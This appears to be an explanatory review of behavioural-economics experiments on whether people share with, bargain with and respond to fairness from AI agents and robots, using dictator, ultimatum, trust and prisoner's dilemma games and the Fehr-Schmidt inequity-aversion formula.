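# Do People's Fairness Judgments Change When the Affected Parties Are AI Agents?

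## What does it mean to test fairness towards an AI, and how is it done?

Behavioural economists and psychologists study fairness by giving people money and a choice about how much of it someone else gets. In these experiments, many people share with strangers they will never meet, and many turn down low offers even though refusing costs them money. Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude in their review, *Social Preferences*, that a large majority of people care about other people's payoffs in some way. More recently, researchers have repeated the experiments with an AI agent (a software system or a robot) in place of the other person, to see whether people still share, refuse low offers and return favours.

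### Deciding a split and receiving a share

Most writing about fairness and AI concerns decisions that AI systems make about people. For example, researchers ask which rule the public would want an algorithm to follow when it matches kidney donors with patients or scores loan applicants. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) collects such results. People preferred similar admission rates across groups when an algorithm selected university applicants, equal false-positive rates when it decided on bail, and priority for the applicants most likely to repay when it allocated loans.

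In experiments on fairness *towards* an AI, a person makes a decision and the AI agent gains or loses from it. Borrowing terms from philosophy, Bonnefon and colleagues call a machine a "moral agent" when it decides and a "moral patient" when it is on the receiving end. They use these labels only to sort experiments and take no position on whether anyone can wrong a machine. Similarly, giving a robot three dollars in a laboratory does not show that the person believes the robot has moral standing, meaning that its interests count for their own sake.

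An AI agent can both make a decision and be affected by one in the same experiment. If it proposes a split that a person can veto, the person's answer determines whether the AI gets anything, so that answer is the relevant measure of fairness towards the AI.

"Fairness" covers at least four things. Generosity is giving up something of one's own so that another party has more. Inequity aversion is dislike of unequal outcomes, whether one has less or more than the other party. Reciprocity is answering kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness, even when doing so leaves one worse off. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A person could hold some of these attitudes towards a machine and not others. For example, she might return a robot's favour but not see its having little as a reason to help it. Experimenters therefore use several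 games, each of which isolates a different attitude, though none does so perfectly.

### The dictator game

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. The recipient cannot retaliate or repay, so the first player has no reason to give out of fear or calculation, and researchers usually treat the amount given as a measure of generosity.

Lehtinen (2024), in *An Outline of the Dictator Game*, traces the game to a 1986 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. Students divided 20 dollars with an anonymous fellow student, either keeping 18 dollars or splitting the money evenly, and 76% split it evenly. In a follow-up, students could share 12 dollars equally with someone who had earlier split unevenly, or 10 dollars equally with someone who had split evenly. 74% chose the second option, giving up a dollar. Both options left the pair equal, so dislike of inequality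 between the two cannot explain this choice, and the students were responding to what the other person had done before.

Later experimenters dropped the follow-up and let the dictator choose any split. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, the largest early one, covers 616 experimental treatments and puts the average gift at 28.35% of the sum. *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients* (Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee, 2026) also cites a newer meta-analysis with an average of 29.56%. Fehr and Charness give a lower figure for the typical experiment, around 20%. Part of the gap is probably because Engel's sample includes variants that raise giving, such as those with a charity as recipient. Gifts also cluster at certain amounts. Lehtinen reports that in Engel's data, about 36% of dictators give nothing, about 17% give exactly half, and 5.44% give everything.

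Small changes in procedure affect how much dictators give. Dictators who had to earn the money give less of it. When the recipient is deserving, more than 20% of dictators give the whole sum. In the newer meta-analysis, people were much more likely to offer nothing when the money was real. These effects matter when researchers choose whether to compare gifts to a robot with published human averages or with gifts to people in the same experiment. Dev and colleagues collected offers to 18 commercially available robots from 451 people in India and the Netherlands, and compared them with published averages. Randomly assigning participants to a human or a machine recipient allows a more reliable comparison, because the stakes, the wording and the source of the money are then the same for both.

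### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder, and if the responder rejects the split, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible.

Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers on the ultimatum game and found that proposers offer 40% of the sum on average and that responders reject 16% of offers. Responders reject offers less often when the share offered or the sum is larger.

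The responder's choice is better evidence of a concern for fairness than the proposer's. A proposer who offers 40% may be fair-minded or may expect a lower offer to be rejected. A responder who rejects an offer in a single anonymous round has nothing to gain, and gives up her own share to leave the proposer with nothing. However, the game alone doesn't establish whether she dislikes having less than the proposer or wants to retaliate for an insulting offer.

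### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 dollars and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 dollars instead of 3) or defects (1 dollar instead of 0), but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

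Discover Magazine's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing* reports a synthesis of 511 experiments with young adults in the United States, in which the rate of cooperation rose from 0.38 in 1956 to 0.46 in 2017. The experiments included group dilemmas as well as two-player ones, so these rates are only a rough guide to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The rate also depends heavily on the payoffs. In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) examined 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants and separated two reasons to defect. Risk is the amount a player loses by cooperating alone (1 dollar in the example), and temptation is the amount she gains by exploiting a cooperator (2 dollars). Risk best explained the variation in cooperation across one-shot games, while temptation best explained it across games with a fixed number of repetitions. The one-shot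 result agrees with the World Economic Forum's *What stops us cooperating?* (2019), which attributes most failures to cooperate to the worry about being exploited, and fewer to greed.

Players who rarely cooperate with a machine may therefore care little about its payoff, or they may expect it to defect. Asking them to predict its move before they choose helps separate these explanations. In repeated games, a machine may also play a different strategy from a person, and players will react to the strategy as well as to the label. Bonnefon and colleagues describe one remedy, in which experimenters deceive players into believing that a human partner is a machine or that a machine partner is a human, so that any remaining difference comes from the belief alone.

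### The trust game

In the trust game, one player, the trustor, sends some of her money to another, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) ran this game with 7,236 people in samples representative of six countries. Both players began with 10 units, and the experimenters tripled whatever the trustor sent. Trustors sent 60% on average, and trustees returned 34% of what they then held. An earlier meta-analysis of 84 experiments had found 50% and 37%.

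If a trustor sends 6 of her 10 units, the trustee then holds 28. If he returns the average share, about 9.5 units, she finishes with 13.5. A wholly selfish trustee would keep all 28.

Researchers commonly use the amount sent to measure trust and the share returned to measure reciprocity, but both measures are approximate because they also reflect generosity. In Kovacs and colleagues' data, the best predictor of how much people sent was how much they gave in a dictator game, ahead of how much they expected to get back. Giving in the dictator game was also the best predictor of how much trustees returned.

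*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) offers an early hint about machines. It pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that people sent less when their counterpart was simulated. For the reasons just given, this could mean that they cared less about the counterpart or had less confidence in it.

### A formula for disliking inequality

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula that accounts for much of this behaviour with two numbers per person. For two players it reads:

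U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

Here x is one's own payoff, y is the other party's, and U is how much one values the outcome. The term with *a* applies only when one has less than the other, and the term with *b* only when one has more. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) note in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* that one can think of *a* as envy and *b* as guilt. If both are zero, a person cares only about their own payoff.

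In the ultimatum game, a responder whose *a* is 0.5 would reject an offer of 20 out of 100. Accepting would leave her 60 behind the proposer, so it would be worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 to her. Rejecting would leave both with nothing, which is worth 0. If a machine made the same offer and she did not mind having less than a machine, her *a* towards it would be 0. Accepting would then be worth 20, so she would accept.

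The same arithmetic gives the smallest offer a person will take out of 100, which is 100a / (1 + 2a). For *a* = 0.5 that is 25. An offer of 20 becomes acceptable only once *a* falls to one third, so an experimenter who makes only that offer would miss a drop from 0.5 to 0.4. To catch smaller changes, experimenters often ask each responder to state in advance what she would do with every possible offer, which is called the strategy method. Oosterbeek and colleagues found responders less willing to accept under this method, so a study has to use it in both the human and the machine condition.

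A dictator who is ahead and gives away one unit loses that unit but narrows the gap by two, so she splits equally if her guilt, *b*, exceeds 0.5 and keeps everything if it is lower. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player who expects her partner to cooperate will cooperate herself if *b* exceeds 0.4, because exploiting the partner is worth 5 − 5*b* to her and cooperating is worth 3. If she expects the partner to defect, no amount of guilt will make her cooperate, because cooperating would leave her behind.

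Fehr and Schmidt originally assumed that 30% of people have an *a* of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. Then 70% of responders would reject an offer of 20 out of 100, and only 10% would reject 40. They also assumed that 40% of people have a *b* of 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or 0. This implies that 40% of dictators would give half and the rest would give nothing, for an average gift of 20%. Real dictators often give something in between, which the formula cannot reproduce because it is built from straight lines.

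Nunnari and Pozzi pooled 289 later estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for *a* and 0.331 for *b*. The estimates varied widely. About 40% of the individual estimates of *a* were zero or negative, and estimates of *a* were higher in strategic games than in tasks where only one person makes a choice. So *a* depends on the task even when everyone involved is human, and a fair comparison between human and machine partners has to hold the task constant.

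The formula also has no term for intentions, although later versions add one, so anger at a mean proposer is counted as part of *a*. If people accept 20 from a machine but reject it from a person, the fitted *a* will be smaller for the machine. This will happen whether they do not mind having less than a machine or do not find its offer insulting. The formula also leaves out priority for the worse off, which needs a separate formula.

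### Two predictions

We can use these tools to ask whether *a* and *b* change when the partner is an AI agent. Two bodies of thought imply opposite answers.

Clifford Nass and colleagues, communication researchers at Stanford University, argued in the 1990s that "computers are social actors". They proposed that people automatically apply social rules to computers in response to cues such as language, without believing that the computer is a person. In one of their experiments, people rated a computer's performance more favorably when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as people are more polite to someone's face. Applied to the games, their hypothesis predicts that *a* and *b* will be roughly the same as they are between humans.

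The rival view is that social norms apply only between humans. On this view, people follow norms because other people hold expectations, suffer losses and take offence, which machines don't do. In the pure form of this view, *a* and *b* are zero when the other player is a machine, and people don't reciprocate. A dictator would then give a machine nothing, a responder would accept any positive offer from it, and a trustee would return none of its money. Everyone would defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a machine.

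Results can also fall in between, and one of the two numbers can change without the other. Someone might feel no guilt at being ahead of a machine and still resent being behind it. Bonnefon and colleagues use "machine penalty" to mean the amount by which people cooperate less with a machine than with a person. A penalty of zero would fit the hypothesis of Nass and colleagues, and a penalty large enough to eliminate cooperation would fit the rival hypothesis.

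Both predictions assume that the machine's payoff is a payoff to someone. But an AI agent's winnings may stay in the research budget or go to a human beneficiary, and in 82% of the 160 experiments in a survey that Bonnefon and colleagues cite, they were left unexplained. A gift to the machine may therefore be a gift to a person, and only an experiment that varies the payoff arrangement can distinguish the two.

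## Do people share money with an AI that cannot respond?

In dictator games with imaginary money, people give robots a large share, although they would give nothing if social norms applied only between humans. In *Behavioral-economic games with commercially available robots*, de Kleijn, Dev and Mukherjee (2024) showed 361 engineering students in India photographs of 18 robots and asked how much of 250 rupees (about 3 dollars) they would give to each. On average the students said they would give half, ranging from 31% for Cubelets, a set of robotic toy blocks, to 74% for Sophia, a humanoid with a lifelike face. The students didn't have to give up any money, so their answers don't tell us whether they would still be generous if it cost them something, or whether their generosity has much to do with the robot.

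### Eighteen robots, with and without real money

The same three researchers, Dev and colleagues, ran four studies to test whether people give less when giving costs them real money. In the first two, 222 students in India and then 84 students in India and the Netherlands divided imaginary money with each of the 18 robots. Both groups gave 48% on average. In the third study, 70 students divided 250 rupees or 10 euros, knowing that the researchers would pick one of their 18 decisions at random and pay them what they had kept. These students gave 35% on average.

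In the fourth study, again with real money, 75 students first said whether they would like to give the robot anything, and named an amount only if they said yes. They said yes 39% of the time, and the average gift fell to 18% of the sum. That average includes the refusals, so those who did give must have given about 46%.

Dev and colleagues suspect that the usual wording puts pressure on people, because asking how much to give suggests that they ought to give something. That seems right, but a yes-or-no question may push people the other way by making it sound sillier to pay a robot, so the 18% figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

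The students also rated each robot on 12 questions, and their answers fell into three groups. Likeability covered whether the robot seemed friendly or creepy and whether the students would want to touch or own it. Anthropomorphism covered whether it looked human, could plan and could feel. Social functionality covered whether they would let it vacuum, cook or look after their family. Higher scores on all three predicted larger gifts, likeability most strongly. In the pooled data from the last three studies, a robot that scored one standard deviation higher on likeability received 0.34 standard deviations more money, while the same increase on either of the other two predicted 0.13 more. The students rated Sophia the most human of the robots, but they liked the robot dog Aibo and the toy-like Miko 2 best.

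These ratings may have influenced the gifts, because students in the last three studies rated each robot just before deciding what to give it and could have treated their liking for it as a reason to give. In the first study, students who rated the robots afterwards gave about as much on average, but no money was at stake. Dev and colleagues also noticed that each participant tended to give to every robot or to none, so many people were apparently deciding mainly whether robots should get money at all.

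None of the four studies had a human recipient. Students gave 35% to pictures of robots, more than the 28% to 30% that players in dictator games usually give to people, so the figure is hard to believe as a measure of how much they cared. An earlier experiment at Leiden University did include a person. In *Anthropomorphization of artificial agents leads to fair and strategic, but not altruistic behavior*, de Kleijn, van Es and colleagues (2019) seated 136 students opposite a woman, a humanoid robot, a spider-like robot or a laptop, and gave them 10 euros to divide. The students took home 18.75% of what they earned in the session. How much they gave depended on which of these they faced, not on how readily they attributed human qualities to it.

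### Robots and rocks

*Human versus robot recipients in dictator games*, a thesis from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, reports four studies comparing Indian and Western European participants' gifts to people, robots, computers and objects such as rocks. When giving cost real money, participants treated people differently from all other recipients and treated robots no differently from rocks. Seeming more like a social being did not help a recipient unless it was human.

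The rock is a useful control because nobody thinks a rock wants money. People must give to it for other reasons, such as habit, a wish to look generous in front of the experimenter, or confusion about where the money goes. If a robot gets no more than a rock does, concern for the robot isn't needed to explain the giving. Some of the 35% in Dev and colleagues' third study could also come from these other reasons, but we can't tell how much without a rock or a person for comparison.

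Gifts to non-human recipients clustered at zero and at half. The thesis interprets this as people deciding in advance whether the norm of sharing applies. If they were responding weakly to a robot's social cues, we might expect many small gifts of 10% or 20%. The clustering is weak evidence by itself, since dictators who give to people also favour zero and half. The match between gifts to robots and gifts to rocks is better evidence, because a robot has many social cues and a rock has none.

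In a pooled analysis of the studies, the author looked first at whether people gave anything, and then at how much the givers gave. The recipient affected whether people shared, but those who shared gave similar amounts whoever or whatever the recipient was.

Average gifts can hide the difference between how many people share and how much they give. In an invented example, 70% of dictators share with a person, 30% share with a robot, and everyone who shares gives 45%. The average gifts are then 31.5% to a person and 13.5% to a robot. Most people give the robot nothing, and a minority treat it exactly as they treat a person, but the averages alone could suggest that people in general care less than half as much about a robot. The robot results in Dev and colleagues' fourth study partly resemble this example. Students refused to share most of the time, and when they did share, they gave close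 to half on average, though the amounts varied widely.

The thesis offers different motives for whether people share and how much they share. Whether they share is consistent with a wish to avoid harming the recipient, which would explain why people share more often with humans, since a person, unlike a rock, can be worse off for getting nothing. How much they share is consistent with inequity aversion, though it is odd to speak of disliking inequality between oneself and a rock. Perhaps some people regard an even split as the proper way to divide money and don't think much about who the recipient is.

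### Dividing a loss

Dictators can also divide a loss. For example, the two players must pay 10 dollars between them, and the dictator decides how much each pays. In the thesis, people divided losses differently from gains with every type of recipient, including objects.

The Fehr-Schmidt formula doesn't predict this. If the dictator pays 2 dollars and the recipient pays 8, the dictator is 6 dollars ahead, just as if she had kept 8 dollars of a 10-dollar gain. Each dollar of the loss she takes on narrows the gap by 2 dollars, as does each dollar of a gain she gives away, so in both cases she will split equally if *b*, her guilt at being ahead, is above 0.5. *Redistribution Over Gains and Losses* argues more generally that people who cared only about distribution should treat gains and losses the same way.

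One possible explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss of 5 dollars more strongly than a gain of 5 dollars. Another is that *a* or *b* changes when there is a loss to divide. The thesis's modelling supports the second. The change came mainly from a larger *b*, meaning a stronger dislike of losing less than the recipient, which would lead dictators to take on more of the loss.

People showed the same shift with objects, so the shift can't depend on sympathy for whoever bears the loss. A positive *b* towards a robot is therefore poor evidence that people feel guilty towards it.

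### Favouring an AI that agrees

*Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that people treat AIs differently from humans. The researchers showed 500 people in the United States a cloud of dots for a second and a half and asked whether it contained more or fewer dots than a stated number. The stated number was always the true count, so neither answer was correct. They told each participant that an earlier participant, or an AI agent, had done the same task. The participant chose how many points this other party would get if it had given the same answer as they had, and how many if it had given the opposite answer. The researchers said the points would become money for the other party. Participants could not give themselves any points.

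Zhuang and colleagues scored the choices from −12 to 12, where 0 meant treating recipients the same whether or not they agreed with the participant, and 12 meant the strongest possible preference for those that agreed. People favoured recipients that agreed with them, and did so about equally for humans and AIs. The estimated difference between the two was 0.047 points, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.606. The researchers had predicted more discrimination against AIs, because people often distrust algorithms. Participants who said they trusted AI more did not behave differently from those who said they trusted it less.

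This result is precise but narrow. Participants lost nothing by giving, so their position was closer to an onlooker's than a dictator's. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers deliberately didn't specify what an AI would do with money. Excluding the 32 of 500 participants who doubted the story did not change the result. The score also measures favouritism rather than the total points people gave, so it could miss a general stinginess towards AIs.

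### Imaginary money and a robot facing the scrapheap

Three experiments with Chinese students suggest that people are not generous to robots even when the money is imaginary and giving it away costs them nothing. *Effects of morality and reputation on sharing behaviors in human-robot teams* (Chen, Hu and Zhai, 2023) asked students to imagine receiving 100 yuan and to divide it with a human or robot partner they had seen in a ten-second video. In the first experiment, 18 students divided the money once with each partner, giving the person 27.5 yuan and the robot 10.6. In the third, 128 students each had only one partner, and they gave 34.7 yuan to a person but 1.9 to a robot.

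The gap closed when the researchers gave students a reason to share. In the second experiment, with 74 students, they told one group that a robot left with too little money would go without maintenance and end up as scrap. This group gave the robot 34.4 yuan, compared with 10.6 yuan in a group that was not told this. They told another group that the recipient would publicly evaluate their decision, and this group gave the robot 34.5 yuan, compared with 12.3 yuan without that warning. Gifts to people stayed between 30 and 33 yuan throughout. The threat of scrapping had a similar effect in the third experiment, raising gifts to the robot from 1.9 to 34.4 yuan.

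Chen and colleagues conclude that people consider morality and reputation by default when they share with a person, but need prompting to do so with a robot. That fits the thesis's suggestion that avoiding harm affects whether people share. But telling students that a small gift will destroy the robot also makes it fairly obvious what the experimenter wants. A student might also pay to save the robot because scrapping an expensive machine seems wasteful, not because they think it would be bad for the robot.

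The samples were also small, with 18 to 20 students per group in the second experiment and 32 in the third. Two of the averages for robots are identical to the second decimal place across experiments. The first and second experiments both report 10.61, and the second and third both report 34.38. That would be a surprising coincidence in separate samples, so there is reason for some caution about the exact figures. But small errors wouldn't erase the gap of more than 30 yuan in the third experiment.

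### Does a real cost explain the difference?

Whether sharing costs people real money doesn't explain all of these results. It could explain why the thesis and Zhuang and colleagues' experiment differ, if people extend social rules to machines only when doing so is free. But Chen and colleagues' students refused to share money even though it was imaginary, and participants in an older experiment treated a computer like a person even though they had real money at stake.

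In *The Sharing Game*, Kennelly and Fantino (2007) had students choose 20 times between taking 7 points while the other player got 9 and taking 5 points while the other player got 3. The researchers told half the students that the other player was a person in the next room and the other half that it was the computer. Within each half, some earned 7 cents a point and the rest played for points alone. Students who played for money chose the larger payoff 64% of the time, whether they were paired with a person or the computer. In a second experiment, which left out the words "game" and "player", the figures were 70% with a person and 66% with the computer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

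Many students took the larger payoff about half the time, which kept the two totals roughly equal. A student who did this throughout earned 8.40 dollars instead of 10.08, so some students with a computer partner gave up as much as 1.68 dollars to keep the computer from getting ahead. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, where *a* is the dislike of being behind, taking the larger payoff twice gives totals of 14 and 18, which is worth 14 − 4*a* to the student. Alternating gives 12 each, which is worth 12, so equalizing makes sense only if *a* is above 0.5. Under the view that norms apply only between humans, *a* should be zero towards a computer.

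In the second experiment, students with a computer partner chose much the same as those who thought they had a human partner. But 38 of the 68 who thought their partner was human said afterwards that they would have chosen differently with a computer.

Real money can also make people less generous to each other, so a drop in gifts to robots may not be specific to robots. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) had people in Britain divide money with an anonymous person online. With 1 pound to divide, average gifts were the same whether the money was real or hypothetical. With 5 pounds, people gave 41% of hypothetical money and 31% of real money. This drop of 10 percentage points is close to the 13 points that Dev and colleagues found with robots, although the countries and sums differed. In the 5-pound experiment, people with a one-in-ten chance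 of being paid gave 42%, about the same as with hypothetical money. Dev and colleagues paid out one decision in 18, so people might give a robot less than the 35% they found if every decision were paid.

Participants may also think they could be paid even when the money is hypothetical. Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked another group how likely they thought a real payment was. Only 10% of those whose instructions asked them to imagine dividing money were sure that no payment would follow. Some of Chen and colleagues' students may also have half expected to be paid, although they were in a laboratory and not on a website where people work for money.

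The experiments also differ in whether the recipient's gain came at the participant's expense, and this fits the results better than real cost does.

| Experiment | Did more for the recipient mean less for the participant? | Was the participant's own money real? | How did people treat the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human versus robot recipients in dictator games* | Yes | Yes, in the results compared here | Worse than a person, and like a rock |
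| Chen and colleagues, without added warnings | Yes | No | Much worse than a person |
| Kennelly and Fantino | No, the larger payoff was larger for both | Yes for half the students | Like a person |
| Zhuang and colleagues | No, participants could not receive points | No | Like a person |

People treated the AI worse when they had to choose between its payoff and their own, even when both payoffs were imaginary. Otherwise, they applied the same rules to an AI as to a person, including rules that cost them money. This fits the thesis's distinction between the two decisions. Chen and colleagues' students could keep everything, so they could decide that a robot wasn't someone to share with. Kennelly and Fantino's students could not exclude the computer, because both of their options paid it something, and Zhuang and colleagues' participants had nothing to gain by excluding the AI.

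Whether sharing costs people real money probably still has some effect, since the thesis does not rule out that people treat robots more socially when the stakes are hypothetical. These four sets of experiments also differ in many other ways, from the country to the kind of AI. A proper test would be a single experiment that varies both the conflict of interest and whether the money is real, and randomly pairs participants with a human, an AI or a rock.

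### What remains of "computers are social actors"

The strong form of Nass and colleagues' hypothesis is that social cues automatically trigger social treatment. The dictator games count against this. Chen and colleagues' robot smiled and raised its hand in the video, and its profile described it as a 24-year-old female graduate student. In the third experiment, students who received no further prompting gave it less than 2 yuan out of 100.

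The experiments that found equal treatment give the hypothesis little support, although both Zhuang and colleagues and Kennelly and Fantino connect their results to it. The machines in these experiments showed almost no social cues. Zhuang and colleagues changed little in their instructions beyond replacing "human" with "AI agent", and Kennelly and Fantino remark that the most personable thing their computer did was to display the word "Welcome!" If people treat such machines like people, social cues can't be the reason. A simpler explanation is that people have habits for dividing things, such as evening out totals and rewarding agreement, and apply them without thinking much about the recipient. The even splits with rocks also fit this explanation.

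A weaker version of the hypothesis, that cues sometimes make a difference, is still plausible. Dev and colleagues' studies found a link between likeability and gifts with both real and imaginary money, and the Leiden students' gifts varied with the appearance of the recipient in front of them. These results are hard to reconcile with the thesis's finding that robots fared no better than rocks. One possible reason for the difference is that Dev and colleagues had each student rate and pay 18 different robots in a row, which encourages people to favour some robots over others even if they wouldn't otherwise think of robots as deserving money.

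Dictator games are also a hard test of the hypothesis, because the recipient never does anything. In the politeness experiment by Nass and colleagues, by contrast, the computer worked with people and then asked them to rate its performance. People who give nothing to a passive robot might still respond socially to a machine that makes them an offer or does them a favour.

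## Do people bargain as fairly with an AI as with a person?

When bargaining, people seem to offer an AI slightly less than they offer a person. It is less clear how they respond to low offers from an AI. They reject these less often than low offers from a person in some experiments, about as often in others, and more often in still others.

### Unfair offers from a computer

In an early brain-scanning experiment, reported in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) had 19 people play the ultimatum game as responders, with 10 dollars to split in each round. Each participant met ten people beforehand and expected to play one round with each of them. They also played ten rounds with a computer. The researchers had actually fixed all the offers in advance, using the same amounts for the people and the computer: 5 dollars five times, 3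 dollars once, 2 dollars twice and 1 dollar twice.

Participants accepted every 5-dollar offer. They refused about half of the 2-dollar offers and 60% of the 1-dollar offers from a person. They refused the computer's offers much less often. The published test statistics imply that they refused about 16% of its 2-dollar offers and 34% of its 1-dollar offers.

In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a responder rejects 2 dollars out of 10 only if *a*, her dislike of getting less than the other player, is above one third. About half of the decisions imply an *a* that high when the offer comes from a person, but only about a sixth do when it comes from the computer. So *a* was lower for the computer but still above zero, whereas it should be zero if norms apply only between humans.

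In the scans, unfair offers from people produced more activity in the anterior insula than unfair offers from the computer did. Other studies link this brain region to pain, anger and disgust. Participants with more activity there also rejected more unfair offers from people. Sanfey and colleagues concluded that people react more emotionally to unfairness from a human. On this reading, responders give up money to punish a person for a slight, but have less reason to punish a computer because it doesn't mean anything by its offer. Zhang (2024) similarly reports that people blame an AI less than a person for an unfair allocation.

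But the computer also differed from the people in having no use for money. A responder who refuses 2 dollars from a person makes that person lose 8 dollars, but if she refuses the same offer from a computer, only she loses anything. So even a responder who didn't care about intentions, and wanted to bring the proposer down to her own level, would have little reason to refuse the computer's offer.

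Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, studied the impunity game, in which a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share while the proposer keeps his. Responders rejected offers least often in this game, even though they reported more anger. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people reject unfair offers to retaliate against the proposer and restore equality, and do so only if rejecting affects what the proposer earns. If that is right, Sanfey and colleagues' participants may have rejected the computer's offers less often because doing so achieved nothing.

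This doesn't explain why they still refused about a third of its 1-dollar offers. Perhaps some people object to a lopsided split whoever is involved. *Rejecting unfairness* describes two experiments in which people rejected unfair offers as often on behalf of a third party, when they had nothing to gain or lose, as they did for themselves. Other people may refuse out of habit, to show the researchers what they think of the offer, or to train the AI if they believe it learns from their answers.

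### Three-stage bargaining with GPT-5.4

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, separated the proposer's identity from who gets the money. They recruited 78 students at the University of Osaka to play ten rounds of a three-stage bargaining game. Player 1 offers player 2 a share of 100 points. If player 2 refuses, she makes a counteroffer, and if player 1 refuses that, he makes a final offer. If she refuses the final offer, both get nothing. With each new stage, points fall to 60% of their previous value for player 1 and to 40% for player 2. Players switched roles at random between rounds, and the researchers paid them for one round at 40 yen a point.

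We can work backwards to find what two players would do if they cared only about money. At the last stage, player 1 could keep almost all 100 points, which by then would be worth 36 to him. To match that, player 2 would have to offer him 60 points at the second stage, because 60 × 0.6 = 36. That would leave her with 40 points, worth 16 after the delay. So player 1 can open by offering her 16 points, and she should accept.

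The researchers divided the students into three groups of 26. Students in the first group bargained with each other. The second group bargained with GPT-5.4, a language model made by OpenAI, and knew that its points would not count towards anyone's pay. The third group also bargained with GPT-5.4, but each student had a 50% chance of being paid what the AI had earned against another student instead of their own earnings. Leaving the AI with more points could therefore increase another student's pay. The instructions told students only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so they had to work out for themselves that their choices could affect someone else.

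| | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4 with a possible human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits, out of 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Students' acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

Students offered a person about 3.5 points more than they offered GPT-5.4, and they proposed an equal split to a person three times as often. The average offer barely changed when another person might benefit from it. Responders, by contrast, were as willing to accept a low offer from GPT-5.4 as from a person, but they almost never refused a low offer when refusing might cost another student money.

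### Were the lower offers less fair?

All three average offers are far above 16, so students did not expect even GPT-5.4 to accept any offer, however low. But offers reflect both fairness and fear of rejection, and fear of rejection alone could explain both the high offers and the differences between them.

Suppose a proposer in an ordinary ultimatum game has 100 points to divide and cares only about her own total. She is sure a person would accept 40 and thinks there is an 80% chance they would accept 30. Offering 40 earns her 60 points and offering 30 earns her 56 on average, so she offers 40. If she thinks an AI has a 90% chance of accepting 30, offering it 30 earns her 63 on average, so she offers 30. She offers the AI 10 points less, even though concern for fairness played no part in either offer. Someone else might care much less about an AI than about a person and still offer it half,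 because she expects it to reject anything lower.

In the group without a beneficiary, GPT-5.4 accepted 82.9% of the students' offers below 50, about the same rate as human responders. The students may have expected it to accept low offers more readily than a person would. Those who played against the AI were slightly more likely to say afterwards that they had tried to find the lowest offer the other side would accept. That approach is strategic, but people may also feel freer to take it when they don't care how well the other side does.

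A dictator game can help separate generosity from strategy, because the recipient can't refuse. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, used this method on language models that were making the offers. They counted a model as strategic if it offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, and 5 of the 10 models did. We could similarly treat what people give an AI that can't refuse as generosity, and anything extra they offer when it can refuse as strategy. Fu and colleagues' students played only the bargaining game, so we don't know how much of their 38 points was generosity and how much was strategy.

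### Why did a beneficiary change the responses but not the offers?

Fu and colleagues' main explanation is the advantage of going first. Player 1 has a strong bargaining position and a selfish reason to exploit it, which may outweigh a mild concern for whoever gets the AI's money. Player 2 has no such position, and her answer directly affects whether the other side earns anything. As evidence, they note that students who went first took 62.4% of the total earnings against GPT-5.4, compared with 57.5% against a person. However, students earned more against GPT-5.4 partly because they offered it less, so this larger advantage can't independently explain the low offers.

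A simpler explanation is that proposers had to give up points to help the beneficiary, while responders did not. A proposer who raises her offer from 38 to 43 gives up 5 points so that someone else may get 5. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a proposer who isn't worried about a refusal will do this only if *b*, her guilt at being ahead, is above 0.5. The average that Nunnari and Pozzi found is 0.331. A responder who accepts 40 leaves 60 for the beneficiary and gives up nothing, since even all 100 points at the next stage would be worth only 40 to her.

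The results also support the view that people refuse low offers from each other to punish whoever made them. A student who accepted 40 from another student ended up with less money than that student. In the third group, a student who accepted 40 from GPT-5.4 might also have ended up with less than the person who was paid the AI's earnings. If students mainly disliked having less than someone else, they should have refused in both cases, but they refused 15% of low offers from a person and 2% of low offers from the AI. Refusing the AI's offer would have hurt a beneficiary who had no part in making it. Part of the difference, though, is probably that having less than someone who might receive the money is less annoying than having less than someone who certainly will.

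### Refusing GPT-5.4 when nobody gets its points

Students in the second group refused 14% of GPT-5.4's low offers, which is harder to explain. Refusing didn't deprive anyone else of money, and it was almost certain to lose them some. GPT-5.4 opened by offering them 40 points in 128 of 130 rounds. Students who refused an opening offer offered about 19 points back on average, which would have left them with about 81, worth only 32 after the delay.

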